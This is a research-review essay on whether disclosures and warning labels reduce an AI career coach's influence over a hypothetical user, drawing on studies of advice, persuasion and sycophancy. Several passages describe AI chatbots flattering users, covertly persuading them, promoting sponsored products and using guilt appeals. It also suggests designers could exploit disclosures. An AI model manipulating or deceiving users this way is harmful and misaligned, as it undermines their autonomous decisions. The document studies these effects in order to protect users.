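When a disclosure tells people plainly what an adviser gains, they usually trust the adviser less. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, found that this happens even when the advice is good. In the first of their six experiments, 374 people read advice online about two lotteries, worth $17 and $13 on average. The adviser always recommended the better one. Some also read that the adviser would get a $10 bonus if they chose that lottery. Of those who read this disclosure, 33% wanted a different adviser next time, compared with 14% of those who didn't, and 85% chose the better lottery, compared with 93%.

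People who could see every prize, and so could check the advice themselves, penalised the adviser at least as much as those who couldn't. This suggests they weren't reacting to a worry that the adviser knew something they didn't. Sah and Feiler conclude that people were judging the adviser's character and asking what kind of person gets into such a position. They call this reaction the disclosure penalty. It can shrink if people learn that the conflict of interest arose from something outside the adviser's control, such as how a whole profession is paid.

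Disclosure can raise trust when advisers recommend something against their own interest, an effect Sah and Feiler call the altruistic signal. They describe an emergency doctor whose patient's father insisted that she have a neck scan she didn't need. The doctor explained that he would earn more by doing the scan but still advised against it. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a British study of how health professionals declare their interests, notes that trust rose in Sah and Feiler's medical scenario, where a doctor advised against a test that would have earned a fee.

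If Mira reacts like the lottery players, she will penalise a fair coach as much as a slanted one, because her employer pays for both. She might reject a conclusion that suited her, in which case the disclosure would have steered her. A designer could also exploit the altruistic signal by having the coach disclose who pays for it and then offer one good reason to take the new job. Mira might then trust it more for the rest of the conversation, including when it asks about her friends.

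Outside the laboratory, the effects on trust have been small. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, by Rose, Sah and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 1,903 patients at an American academic hospital. All had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year, and the researchers mailed disclosures to a randomly chosen group. These patients knew more about their doctors' finances than the others, but did not differ significantly in how much they trusted their doctor or the hospital. An earlier trial of mailed letters, described in the British study, also found no overall change in trust. About a fifth of the patients who remembered the letter three months later said they trusted their doctor more, though those who remembered it may not be typical of those who received it.

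American law now makes companies publish their payments to doctors. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* compared most of the country with three states that already had such laws. After national publication began, trust in the medical profession, which had averaged 15.3 points, fell by 0.35 points more in the rest of the country than in those three states. The difference was statistically significant but small, and only 144 people in the sample lived in the three states.

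Perhaps patients ignore payments because they know their own doctors. In the same national survey, people gave their own doctor 20.5 on the trust scale but the profession only 15.4. Patients can believe that drug companies influence doctors without believing that they influence the doctor they have been seeing for years. Mira could come to feel the same way about a coach that remembers her friends' names. But these figures don't show whether patients followed their doctors' advice more or less often, and trust and compliance don't always go together.

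The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants, in which people were trusted less when they admitted using AI. The loss of trust was similar whether they disclosed voluntarily or because they had to, according to Schilke and Reimann's summary in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). It was smaller, but didn't disappear, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. People were trusted even less if somebody else exposed their AI use.

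Disclosing the use of AI can lower trust or raise it. The review in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports both effects in advertising. A study of research summaries described in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found that without a disclosure, readers speculated about whether an AI had written the text. Disclosure ended this speculation and increased trust. These findings don't apply directly to Mira's coach, because Mira knows it is an AI and is not judging a person for using one. They would apply to a human career counsellor who admitted that an AI had written the questions.

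### Following advice without trusting it

Mira could also distrust the coach and still do as it suggests. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), tested this in six experiments with real prizes. In the first, they recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and made half of them advisers. The other half, the choosers, each picked one of two dice to roll for a prize. Die A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people preferred it when nobody advised them. But most of the advisers got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked die B.

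The choosers could see all the prizes, so they didn't need advice to know which die was better. They made their choice in front of the adviser. In one group, the adviser handed over a written statement that began "First, I should let you know" and explained that the adviser would get a roll only if the chooser picked die B.

Most of these advisers recommended die B. Among the choosers who heard that recommendation, 81% followed it with the statement, compared with 53% without it. Yet those who had the statement trusted the advice less (2.86 out of 5, compared with 3.35) and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort at the thought of refusing.

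The later experiments varied the prizes, who made the disclosure and whether the adviser was watching. The table shows how many people took the worse die after an adviser recommended it.

| Situation | No disclosure | Adviser discloses | Third party discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 53% | 81% | not tested |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% | not tested |
| Chooser asked to keep the third party's note secret | not tested | 84% | 52% |
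| Adviser knows about the third party's note | not tested | 92% | 72% |
| Adviser doesn't know about the third party's note | not tested | 92% | 47% |
| Choice made in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% | not tested |
| The same choosers, reconsidering alone | 28% | 50% | not tested |
| Choice made alone from the start | 15% | 59% | not tested |
| Adviser knows one prize that the chooser doesn't | 64% | 87% | not tested |

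Sah and colleagues call the pressure to help the "panhandler effect", after the beggar whom people cross the street to avoid. An adviser who says "I gain if you choose B" can seem to be asking for a favour. This would explain why it mattered who made the disclosure. In the fourth experiment, all three groups knew about the adviser's interest and had about the same level of trust. But 47% followed the bad advice when the adviser didn't know they knew, 72% when the adviser knew they knew, and 92% when the adviser told them.

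Sah and colleagues argue that people who chose die B weren't just being kind. Kindness is a plausible explanation because, in a pilot survey, people said they would pay about $30 to roll die A and $11 to roll die B. Choosing die B therefore meant giving up roughly $19 of value so that a stranger could have a roll worth up to $30. But the researchers reason that kind people wouldn't have liked the adviser less or been less happy with their choice. Kind people also wouldn't have changed their minds once the adviser left, as 43% of those who had chosen die B in public did.

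This is a good answer for the people who switched, but a weaker one for the rest. Of the people who chose alone from the start, 59% took the worse die if they knew about the adviser's interest, compared with 15% if they didn't. Some of them may still have felt watched, since the adviser would learn their choice a few days later by receiving a voucher or not. Others may have wanted to help the adviser. The choosers' reports of pressure don't settle whether it caused their choices, because people gave them after choosing, when they might have been looking for a way to explain what they did.

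Privacy, time to reconsider and disclosure by a third party all reduced compliance with the bad advice. The best of these arrangements seem to have undone the harm from disclosure without adding much protection. When the disclosure came in a note from a third party, between 47% and 72% of people still took the worse die, compared with 53% of those in the first experiment who received no disclosure. The comparison is rough because the prizes differed slightly between experiments.

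### The fear of seeming to accuse

*Insinuation Anxiety* proposes that disclosing a fee can make patients afraid to refuse their doctor's advice. If a patient turns down a clinical trial when no fee has been disclosed, the doctor may assume that she dislikes risk or is happy with her present drug. Once the doctor has mentioned a fee for enrolling her, refusing can look like an accusation that the fee has corrupted the advice. Insinuation anxiety is the patient's fear of giving that impression. It is different from feeling that she owes the doctor a commission, which people don't usually feel.

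The effect appeared in all three medical experiments, in which people imagined being a patient and listened to a recorded doctor. In one with 112 people, mentioning a referral fee raised insinuation anxiety from 2.41 to 3.13 out of 5 and lowered trust from 4.02 to 3.68. In the experiment with 785 people, the anxiety was milder when a receptionist gave the information than when the doctor did, and about as strong whether or not the law required the disclosure. In the other experiment, people felt less of this anxiety if the doctor said he had nothing to gain.

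But disclosure didn't make these imaginary patients more willing to accept the treatment. It made no significant difference in the smallest experiment and made them less willing in the two larger ones. Distrust reduced their willingness, usually by more than anxiety increased it. The researchers suspect that people underestimate how awkward it would be to refuse a real doctor.

The researchers then tried a real interaction on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. An interviewer offered 253 passengers $5 for completing a short survey. Afterwards they could take the cash or enter a lottery that paid between $0 and $10, with an average of $4.72. The interviewer got 50 cents for each person who entered. When he gave no advice, 8% entered. When he recommended the lottery, 20% did, and when he also mentioned his "small bonus", 42% did. When he recommended it and mentioned some risk instead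 of the bonus, 17% entered, so the rise wasn't due to his saying more.

Nearly all the increase came from women, 15% of whom entered without the disclosure and 47% with it. Among men, the figures were 32% and 29%. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference, and the same middle-aged man interviewed everyone, so the difference may have more to do with him than with women in general. It is also unclear how much insinuation anxiety contributed, since it rose only from 2.59 to 2.89, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Entering the lottery cost people an average of 28 cents, so many may simply have been doing the interviewer a small favour.

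### Would anyone feel this pressure with software?

All the advisers in these experiments were human, or at least had human voices. The panhandler effect depends on someone who gains from a choice and wants it made, and insinuation anxiety on someone who could take a refusal as an insult. Mira's coach isn't paid, and closing its window doesn't hurt anyone's feelings, so both pressures are probably weaker.

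But her employer does gain, and she will still work there if she stays. The disclosure about who profits could sound to her like a request from her employer. Her choice wouldn't be private either, because the employer will notice if she resigns. Whether the employer can also read the conversation may matter a good deal. Sah and colleagues expect the pressure to be stronger in a continuing relationship than between strangers at a truck, and most people have a closer relationship with their employer than with a chatbot.

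A designer could also make a coach exert some of the social pressure that a person can. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI systems used guilt and appeals for sympathy to influence people. If a coach answered Mira's doubts with "I'm sorry you feel you can't trust me", she might feel insinuation anxiety even though she knows it is software.

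The closest evidence suggests that this pressure isn't inevitable. Sah and Feiler's advisers gave written advice online, and disclosure made people less likely to follow it. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues with 488 people, a chatbot pursued a hidden aim, and some participants saw an added interface that exposed its tactics and incentives. Those participants thought worse of the chatbot, and their beliefs moved 78% less in the direction it was pushing. However, the disclosure came from the interface rather than the chatbot, so it was closer to a note from a third party than to an adviser's own statement.

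To test for social pressure, researchers could give people facing a real choice the same coach and the same facts about who profits. The coach would disclose those facts to a random half during the conversation, and the others would read them on a separate screen beforehand. The researchers could also vary whether the paying company would see the transcript. If more people followed the coach when it made the disclosure itself, or when the company would see the transcript, social pressure would be the likely reason.

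### What seems to decide the direction

The best-supported factor in compliance is whether someone who might mind a refusal will see it. The die experiments varied this directly, and people followed the bad advice less when the adviser couldn't see them refuse or didn't know they had received the disclosure. We can only guess whether the same holds when the person who might mind is behind a piece of software.

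Whether disclosure raises or lowers trust is harder to predict. It seems to depend partly on how much people think about the disclosure, since the blog readers were less impressed when they considered it carefully. It may also depend on whether people take the disclosure as information about the adviser's skill or motives. A surgeon who says that surgeons lean towards surgery reminds the patient of his expertise, while an adviser who announces a $10 bonus mainly reminds people of the bonus. What people already suspected may matter too, because a disclosure can reassure someone who had imagined worse. These last two explanations are conjecture, because they come from comparing studies that differed in many other ways.

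If they are right, the wording of a notice could decide its effect. "Leading employers provide this coach to their staff" and "Your employer saves money if you stay" could both be true of Mira's coach, but the first sounds more like a recommendation than a warning. There is some evidence against this. Rose and colleagues described payments to doctors in terms of risks for some patients and benefits for others, and the wording made no difference. But their letters were about doctors the patients were already due to see. The firm behind Mira's coach could try ten truthful notices on its users and keep the one after which the most people stayed.

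## Are people who have been warned about an AI's slant still moved by it?

Even if Mira reads her coach's notice, understands it, believes it and feels no pressure from anyone to stay in her job, the coach might still influence her conclusion as much as if she had never read it. Researchers test this by giving everyone the same AI, changing only what people read about it, and comparing their final views. In these experiments, some warnings made no visible difference, while others cut the AI's influence by a quarter or more.

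### A label on a flatterer

Of these experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues' comes closest to Mira's situation because the participants discussed their own lives. The researchers analysed data from 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute, for example over excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each person exchanged eight rounds of messages about the dispute with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable, and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about one.

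About a quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat for the whole conversation. The plain banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third repeated that warning and said that such behaviour had "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

The plain banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two warnings about flattery lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot, by 0.18 standard deviations for the shorter warning and 0.16 for the longer one, and both lowered its perceived objectivity by 0.11. People who saw these warnings also said they were less likely to come back, but they felt just as understood and validated as those who saw no label.

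Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. No label changed either rating significantly. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give "a false sense of protection".

A result can fail to reach significance because there was no effect or because the experiment was too small to detect one. To separate these cases, the researchers had decided to accept that a label had no meaningful benefit only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement of d = 0.15 or more. Improvement meant feeling less in the right or being more willing to make amends.

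| Outcome and label | Estimated improvement (d) | Largest improvement within the interval | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling less in the right: plain banner | 0.05 | 0.15 | Inconclusive, but borderline |
| Feeling less in the right: flattery warning | 0.08 | 0.19 | Inconclusive |
| Feeling less in the right: flattery and harm | 0.09 | 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Willingness to make amends: plain banner | 0.03 | 0.14 | No meaningful benefit |
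| Willingness to make amends: flattery warning | 0.06 | 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| Willingness to make amends: flattery and harm | −0.01 | 0.09 | No meaningful benefit |

Only two of the six results meet the rule. Both results for the shorter flattery warning are inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show that this warning is useless. The contrast between people's changed view of the chatbot and their unchanged view of themselves is also weaker than it sounds. Under the longer warning, the chatbot's perceived objectivity fell by 0.11, which was significant, but people's feeling of being in the right fell nearly as much, by 0.09, which was not. The contrast is clearer for making amends, where the longer warning had no effect.

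Every chatbot in the experiment flattered users, so the results can't show how much influence there was for a warning to remove. For evidence of that influence, Ibrahim and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict.

### Telling people that it is an AI

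Other researchers have also found that a plain AI label has little effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some readers saw a label naming an AI or a human as the author, and 94.6% of them believed it. The labels did not significantly change how far readers' views moved, how accurate they found the message or whether they meant to share it. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that, overall, learning that an AI had produced statements about men and women made little difference to how much people agreed with the statements.

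Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people found the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert.

The best evidence on live chatbots comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In the study, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, using facts and evidence and hiding its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points when a card before the chat and a permanent banner both said that the chatbot was an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out the labels changing the chatbot's effect by more than 3.7 points in either direction.

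This happened because the label gave people no new information, not because they overlooked it. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But in every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% knew they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Mira already knows that her coach is an AI, so she would gain just as little from being told.

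### Telling people that someone wants to persuade them

The remaining participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same card with an added box, which warned that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, and said it had instructions not to admit this. This version also quoted those instructions and said that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions. Everyone who saw a card had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds.

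With the longer card, support rose by 6.3 points, half as much as without a label. The card's estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. People who saw the card found the conversation more manipulative and argued more with the chatbot in their heads. They also wrote slightly more messages, so giving up early doesn't explain the smaller rise. The design doesn't show which part of the card helped, since everyone who saw it was told about the aim, the method and the concealment together.

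The card's effect was d = 0.25, only a little more than the 0.20 that Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't rule out. If flattery influences people about as strongly as this chatbot's arguments did, a warning could remove a good part of that influence and still look like a failure in an experiment the size of theirs.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports that a much less specific warning also worked. The warning explained that language models may present information selectively, can have motives other than accuracy, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, chatbots argued about housing or one of 15 other political questions. People who had read the warning changed their views 48% less than people who hadn't (95% interval 37% to 60%). Some participants in the second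 experiment were also told which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference.

The 48% figure is an average of the percentage reductions across topics. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning moved by about 8 points and the warning reduced that by about 2, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. But the 8-point figure is very uncertain, and it isn't a clean measure of persuasion, because the chatbot mostly argued against people's initial answers, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time anyway. The warning did reduce the AI's influence, but it is less clear by how much.

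Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly in either experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues found almost the reverse, since their warnings lowered trust in the chatbot without clearly lowering its influence. A designer therefore can't tell whether a notice protects Mira by asking how much she trusts the coach.

A warning can also make people less open to a true claim. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that mainstream economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. People who had first read that its training data might bias it against their own party's views moved towards the economists' view 23% less than people who had read nothing.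 The reduction was 28% when the warning included facts suggesting that the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, supported the other party. Among people who had held their belief strongly, 34% of those who had read nothing reversed it, compared with 22% of those who had read this fuller warning.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a neutral notice, which said that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to make them balanced. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this notice did. Orchinik and Rand found that naming a side added nothing, but their general warning already mentioned motives and manipulation, which the neutral notice didn't. People may resist more when they suspect someone of working against them than when they learn that a system is imperfect. DiGiuseppe and Robison think that claims of partisan bias may matter less for a topic like career advice, which would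 include Mira's case.

The largest reduction was still the 78% that Smith and colleagues achieved with their interface exposing a chatbot's tactics and incentives.

### Warnings about autocomplete

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested autocomplete, which suggests the next words while someone types but doesn't argue with them. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some with a version whose suggestions favoured one side. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes both experiments in detail.

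In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education. One group received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and a third wrote without help. Afterwards, the autocomplete users were nearly half a point closer to the AI's side, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who had written without help. The list had a weaker effect. The shift appeared even among the 30% or so of autocomplete users who accepted no suggestions, although people who chose to ignore the tool may have differed from the others to begin with.

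The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person moved. They warned some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Both groups still moved towards the AI's side, and neither the warning nor the debriefing detectably reduced the shift.

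Few people noticed the bias on their own. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that around three-quarters of those who had used the AI called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had affected their thinking.

The warnings may have failed partly because of their wording. Science News compares them to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, describes a stronger warning. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Naaman says the team told people "that the AI is going to be (or was) biased". Neither account mentions telling people which side the AI favoured or that someone had chosen that side.

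Dolan reports that Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to the suggestion to have any effect. That is worth testing, but timing alone doesn't explain the results so far. Ibrahim and colleagues kept banners on the screen throughout the conversation without a clear benefit, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though participants read it before the conversation.

### Sponsored recommendations

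Mira's employer benefits if she stays, so she might hope that a notice disclosing this financial interest would protect her. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the nearest experiment, in which 2,012 people shopped for an e-book in a large catalogue, using either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 26.8% when the assistant only listed those books first and 61.2% when it was instructed to promote them.

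Another group used an assistant with the same instructions, but read beforehand that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those books. Of this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than in the group without the warning and labels. That difference was not statistically significant. Given the margins of error, the true fall could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points, so this result is also inconclusive about whether the warning and label worked. The comparison is also slightly weaker than one within a single experiment, because the researchers tested the labelled assistant a few weeks after the unlabelled one.

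Salvi and colleagues also tested whether debriefing changed people's choices. After choosing a book, people could keep it or swap it for a dollar, and roughly a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the groups whose assistant had promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. So most people who had chosen to keep their book still did after learning why the assistant had recommended it.

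The drop was just as large among those who had read the warning and seen the labels. If they had already taken the promotion into account, they should have learned little from the debriefing. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed which books were sponsored without realizing that the assistant's arguments were part of the promotion.

### How the successes differ from the failures

Except for the interface by Smith and colleagues, the successful warnings were all about a chatbot that argued for a position on a political or economic question. People who expect an argument can look for its weak points and answer back, and participants seem to have done so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants reported more counterarguing, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read the fuller partisan warning wrote more and argued more.

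It is harder to argue with autocomplete, which supplies the user's own next words, or with a flatterer, who agrees with everything. The book assistant did make arguments, but its treatment of the unsponsored books seems to have mattered more than its praise for the sponsored ones. Salvi and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. A "Sponsored" label on one book doesn't alert people to a dull description of another. A coach that asks Mira about losses first is more like this assistant than like a debater, because it affects how much attention each option gets without making a claim she can dispute.

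The topic may also matter, because people might defend a view about themselves differently from a view about housing policy. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Marvel and Ju of flattering AI in political discussions, in which warning labels also failed to reduce people's overconfidence. That suggests flattery is hard to resist even when the subject is politics.

The content of the warnings varied along with the type of AI. The successful ones mostly told people that someone might be using the AI to change their minds or that it was biased against their side, while Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings described a habit of the chatbot. Stating a motive may not be enough, since Salvi and colleagues' shoppers learned about a commercial motive and showed no clear benefit. To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tool, a study would have to give the same warning to users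 of a debating chatbot, a flattering one and an autocomplete tool, and nobody has done this yet.

All of these experiments measured people's reactions on the same day, after a single session. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests their results may not carry over to everyday life. For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 that a single openly persuasive conversation produced. The effect was small mainly because the subject rarely came up. This is less reassuring for Mira, who brings up the subject at once by consulting her coach about the very decision it might influence.

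### Noticing without a warning

People can also notice an influence without being told about it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three shares, discuss them with an AI that recommended a particular ranking, and rank them again. When the AI adapted its arguments to a person's values and circumstances, 59% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it didn't. They noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced, but still moved further towards the AI's recommendation. They didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy, so a higher opinion of it doesn't seem to be the reason. Nobody received a warning, and some participants may have been happy to take advice that suited them.

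In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) told participants about an influence they couldn't have noticed. Each of the 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot also received data on their heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to adapt its tone. The experimenter revealed this capability after the second conversation.

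Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data than when it didn't. Afterwards, the difference was 0.33 points, and ratings were lower overall. The disclosure didn't detectably change how people's opinions moved. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position 53% of the time when it had the data and 26% when it didn't. One participant who knew about the sensing said they "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

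The study can't establish that this is another case in which disclosure lowers people's opinion of an AI without lowering its influence, though it looks like one. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so anything else that changed between the first two conversations and the last two could have caused the fall in ratings. By then people were more tired, more used to the headset and discussing different topics. With only 24 participants, the study could also have missed a sizeable effect on opinions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge these limits and treat the comparison as secondary.

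The order of information can influence people too. In a shopping experiment with 278 people, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (*First Impressions*, 2026) showed AI summaries of product reviews before or after the reviews themselves. The summaries influenced people more when shown first. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a coach that asks about losses before gains, but the researchers didn't tell participants about the effect of order, so it is unclear whether a warning would have reduced it.

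### What nobody has told users yet

The table sorts the experiments by the five statements Mira's coach could make. It also includes a sixth statement, that someone may be using the AI to persuade, which worked best.

| What people learned | Closest tests | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr; Ibrahim and colleagues | Close to none in the first test; none detected in the second |
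| That someone may be using it to persuade | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr; Orchinik and Rand | Reduced by about half, though perhaps less in the second test |
| Which way it leans | DiGiuseppe and Robison (against one's party); Ibrahim and colleagues (towards the user) | Reduced by 23% to 28%; mostly inconclusive |
| That it is biased, apparently without a direction | Williams-Ceci and colleagues | No reduction detected |
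| How it works | Wei and colleagues | No change detected, in a very small study |
| Who profits | Salvi and colleagues | Inconclusive |
| How often another design would have changed the answer | None | Unknown |

Some notices fit in more than one row. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's longer card also described the chatbot's method, and Smith and colleagues' interface covered both how a chatbot worked and what it stood to gain. These combinations did well, but they don't show what effect describing the method would have by itself.

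Many designers couldn't truthfully give the most successful warning. If Mira's employer had ordered a coach that talks people into staying, the notice could disclose that, and she might resist it as the people in the political experiments did. But if the coach leans towards staying only because its designer chose an order of questions that seemed sensible, nobody is trying to persuade her. An honest notice could then report only a measured tendency among the coach's users. None of these experiments tested a notice about an unintended lean like this, or told people about the order of an AI's questions, its habit of repeating some remarks and not others, or its rule for ending the conversation.

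To test a notice about order, a designer could randomly assign each person an order and, separately, whether they see the notice. Suppose that without the notice, 60 in 100 people decline the job after starting with losses and 40 in 100 after starting with gains, as in Mira's case. If the figures with the notice are 55 and 45, the notice has halved the effect of the order. If they are 50 and 30, the notice has made both groups more likely to accept the job, but the order still changes at least 20 answers in 100. A firm that looked only at the people who started with losses would see a fall from 60 to 50 and might wrongly conclude that its notice had made them less influenced by the order.

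## Why does knowing about an influence not remove it?

Psychologists have long studied correction, the attempt to remove the effect of something that people have learned is skewing their judgement. It can be easy, as when a man who knows that his bathroom scale reads two kilos too high subtracts two kilos. Mira, who has learned that her coach starts with losses, would have to make a similar adjustment to a decision.

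### What correction takes

In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what a person needs in order to correct a bias, and *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates these requirements. She must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over her response to adjust it. The man with the scale meets every condition. If he knew only that the scale was wrong, he couldn't tell whether to add or subtract, and if he knew only that it read high, he wouldn't know how much to subtract.

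The five statements that Mira's coach could make supply different parts of what she needs to know.

| What the disclosure states | Makes her aware of an influence? | Gives its direction? | Gives its size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That she is talking to an AI | No | No | No |
| Which way it leans | Yes | Yes | No |
| How it works | Yes, if she sees why order matters | Only if she works it out | No |
| Who profits | It gives her grounds for suspicion | It suggests one | No |
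| How often another design would have changed the answer | Yes | Yes, once she knows her own answer | For the group, but not for her |

None of the statements gives her more control over her response. Any of them might make her want to correct that response, and the one about her employer's savings probably would.

Mira may not want to correct for the influence, though. In *Intentionally “Biased”*, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found that people sometimes deliberately use information they were told to ignore, and that they can be persuaded not to. So some people who seem unable to correct for an influence may be choosing not to. Mira would have a better excuse than most people in experiments, because moving would mean losing her friends, and she has good reason to take that into account.

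She can also know that the order influences people without seeing it influence her. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people may have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, only to the results. If that is right, Mira can look back over her conversation and see that she strongly wished to stay near her friends, but she can't tell whether she would have felt this as strongly after a different opening question.

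### Mira's chances

Mira can use the designer's totals to estimate how likely it is that the order decided her conclusion. In those totals, 60 in 100 people decline when the coach starts with losses, compared with 40 in 100 when it starts with gains. Suppose starting with losses never turns a refusal into an acceptance. Then 40 of the 60 would have declined after either opening, and the other 20 would have accepted if the coach had started with gains. Mira is one of the 60, so if she is typical of them, there is a one in three chance that her conclusion depended on the order. She can't tell from the totals or her conversation whether it did.

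The notice's figure, "at least 20 in 100 people would have answered differently," is an average over everyone, but a reader could easily mistake it for their own chance. Among people who heard about losses first, the chance is at least one in three for those who declined and could be zero for those who accepted.

Some people may well be moved the opposite way. A man who hears a list of losses might take the job to prove that he isn't timid, yet decline it after a list of gains because it sounded like a sales pitch. Let $d$ be the number of people in 100 who would decline only if the coach started with gains. To produce the same totals, $20 + d$ people must decline only if it starts with losses, so Mira's chance is

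$$P = \frac{20 + d}{60}$$

Since only 40 people decline after gains first, $d$ can't be more than 40.

| $d$ | Decline either way | Decline only after losses first | Accept either way | Mira's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | One in three |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | Two in three |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 | Certain |

Every row gives the same totals of 60 and 40, so repeating the test on more people wouldn't show the designer which row is correct. The last row is far-fetched, because it would mean that everyone's answer depended on the order. But without an assumption about $d$, Mira can only say that her chance is between one third and one.

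Even an exact figure would be hard to use. The man with the scale can subtract two kilos, but Mira has to either take the job or decline it, so she can't adjust her decision by a fraction. If all 60 people kept their decisions, 20 of them (taking $d$ as zero) would be keeping one that the order of questions had settled. If all 60 reversed them, 40 would be taking a job that they would have turned down after either opening. If Mira learned that she was one of the 20, she would know that the other order would have led her to accept, but not that accepting was right. Correction normally assumes that there is an undistorted answer, such as the man's true weight, but neither order of questions is neutral.

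### Asking again in the other order

If Mira started a new conversation and had the coach ask about gains first, her answer wouldn't show what she would have decided had the first conversation begun that way. The 100 people who started with gains hadn't already discussed the question, but Mira has spent twenty minutes on losses, put her reasons into words and told the coach what she decided. She might therefore decline again even if the order had affected her first answer.

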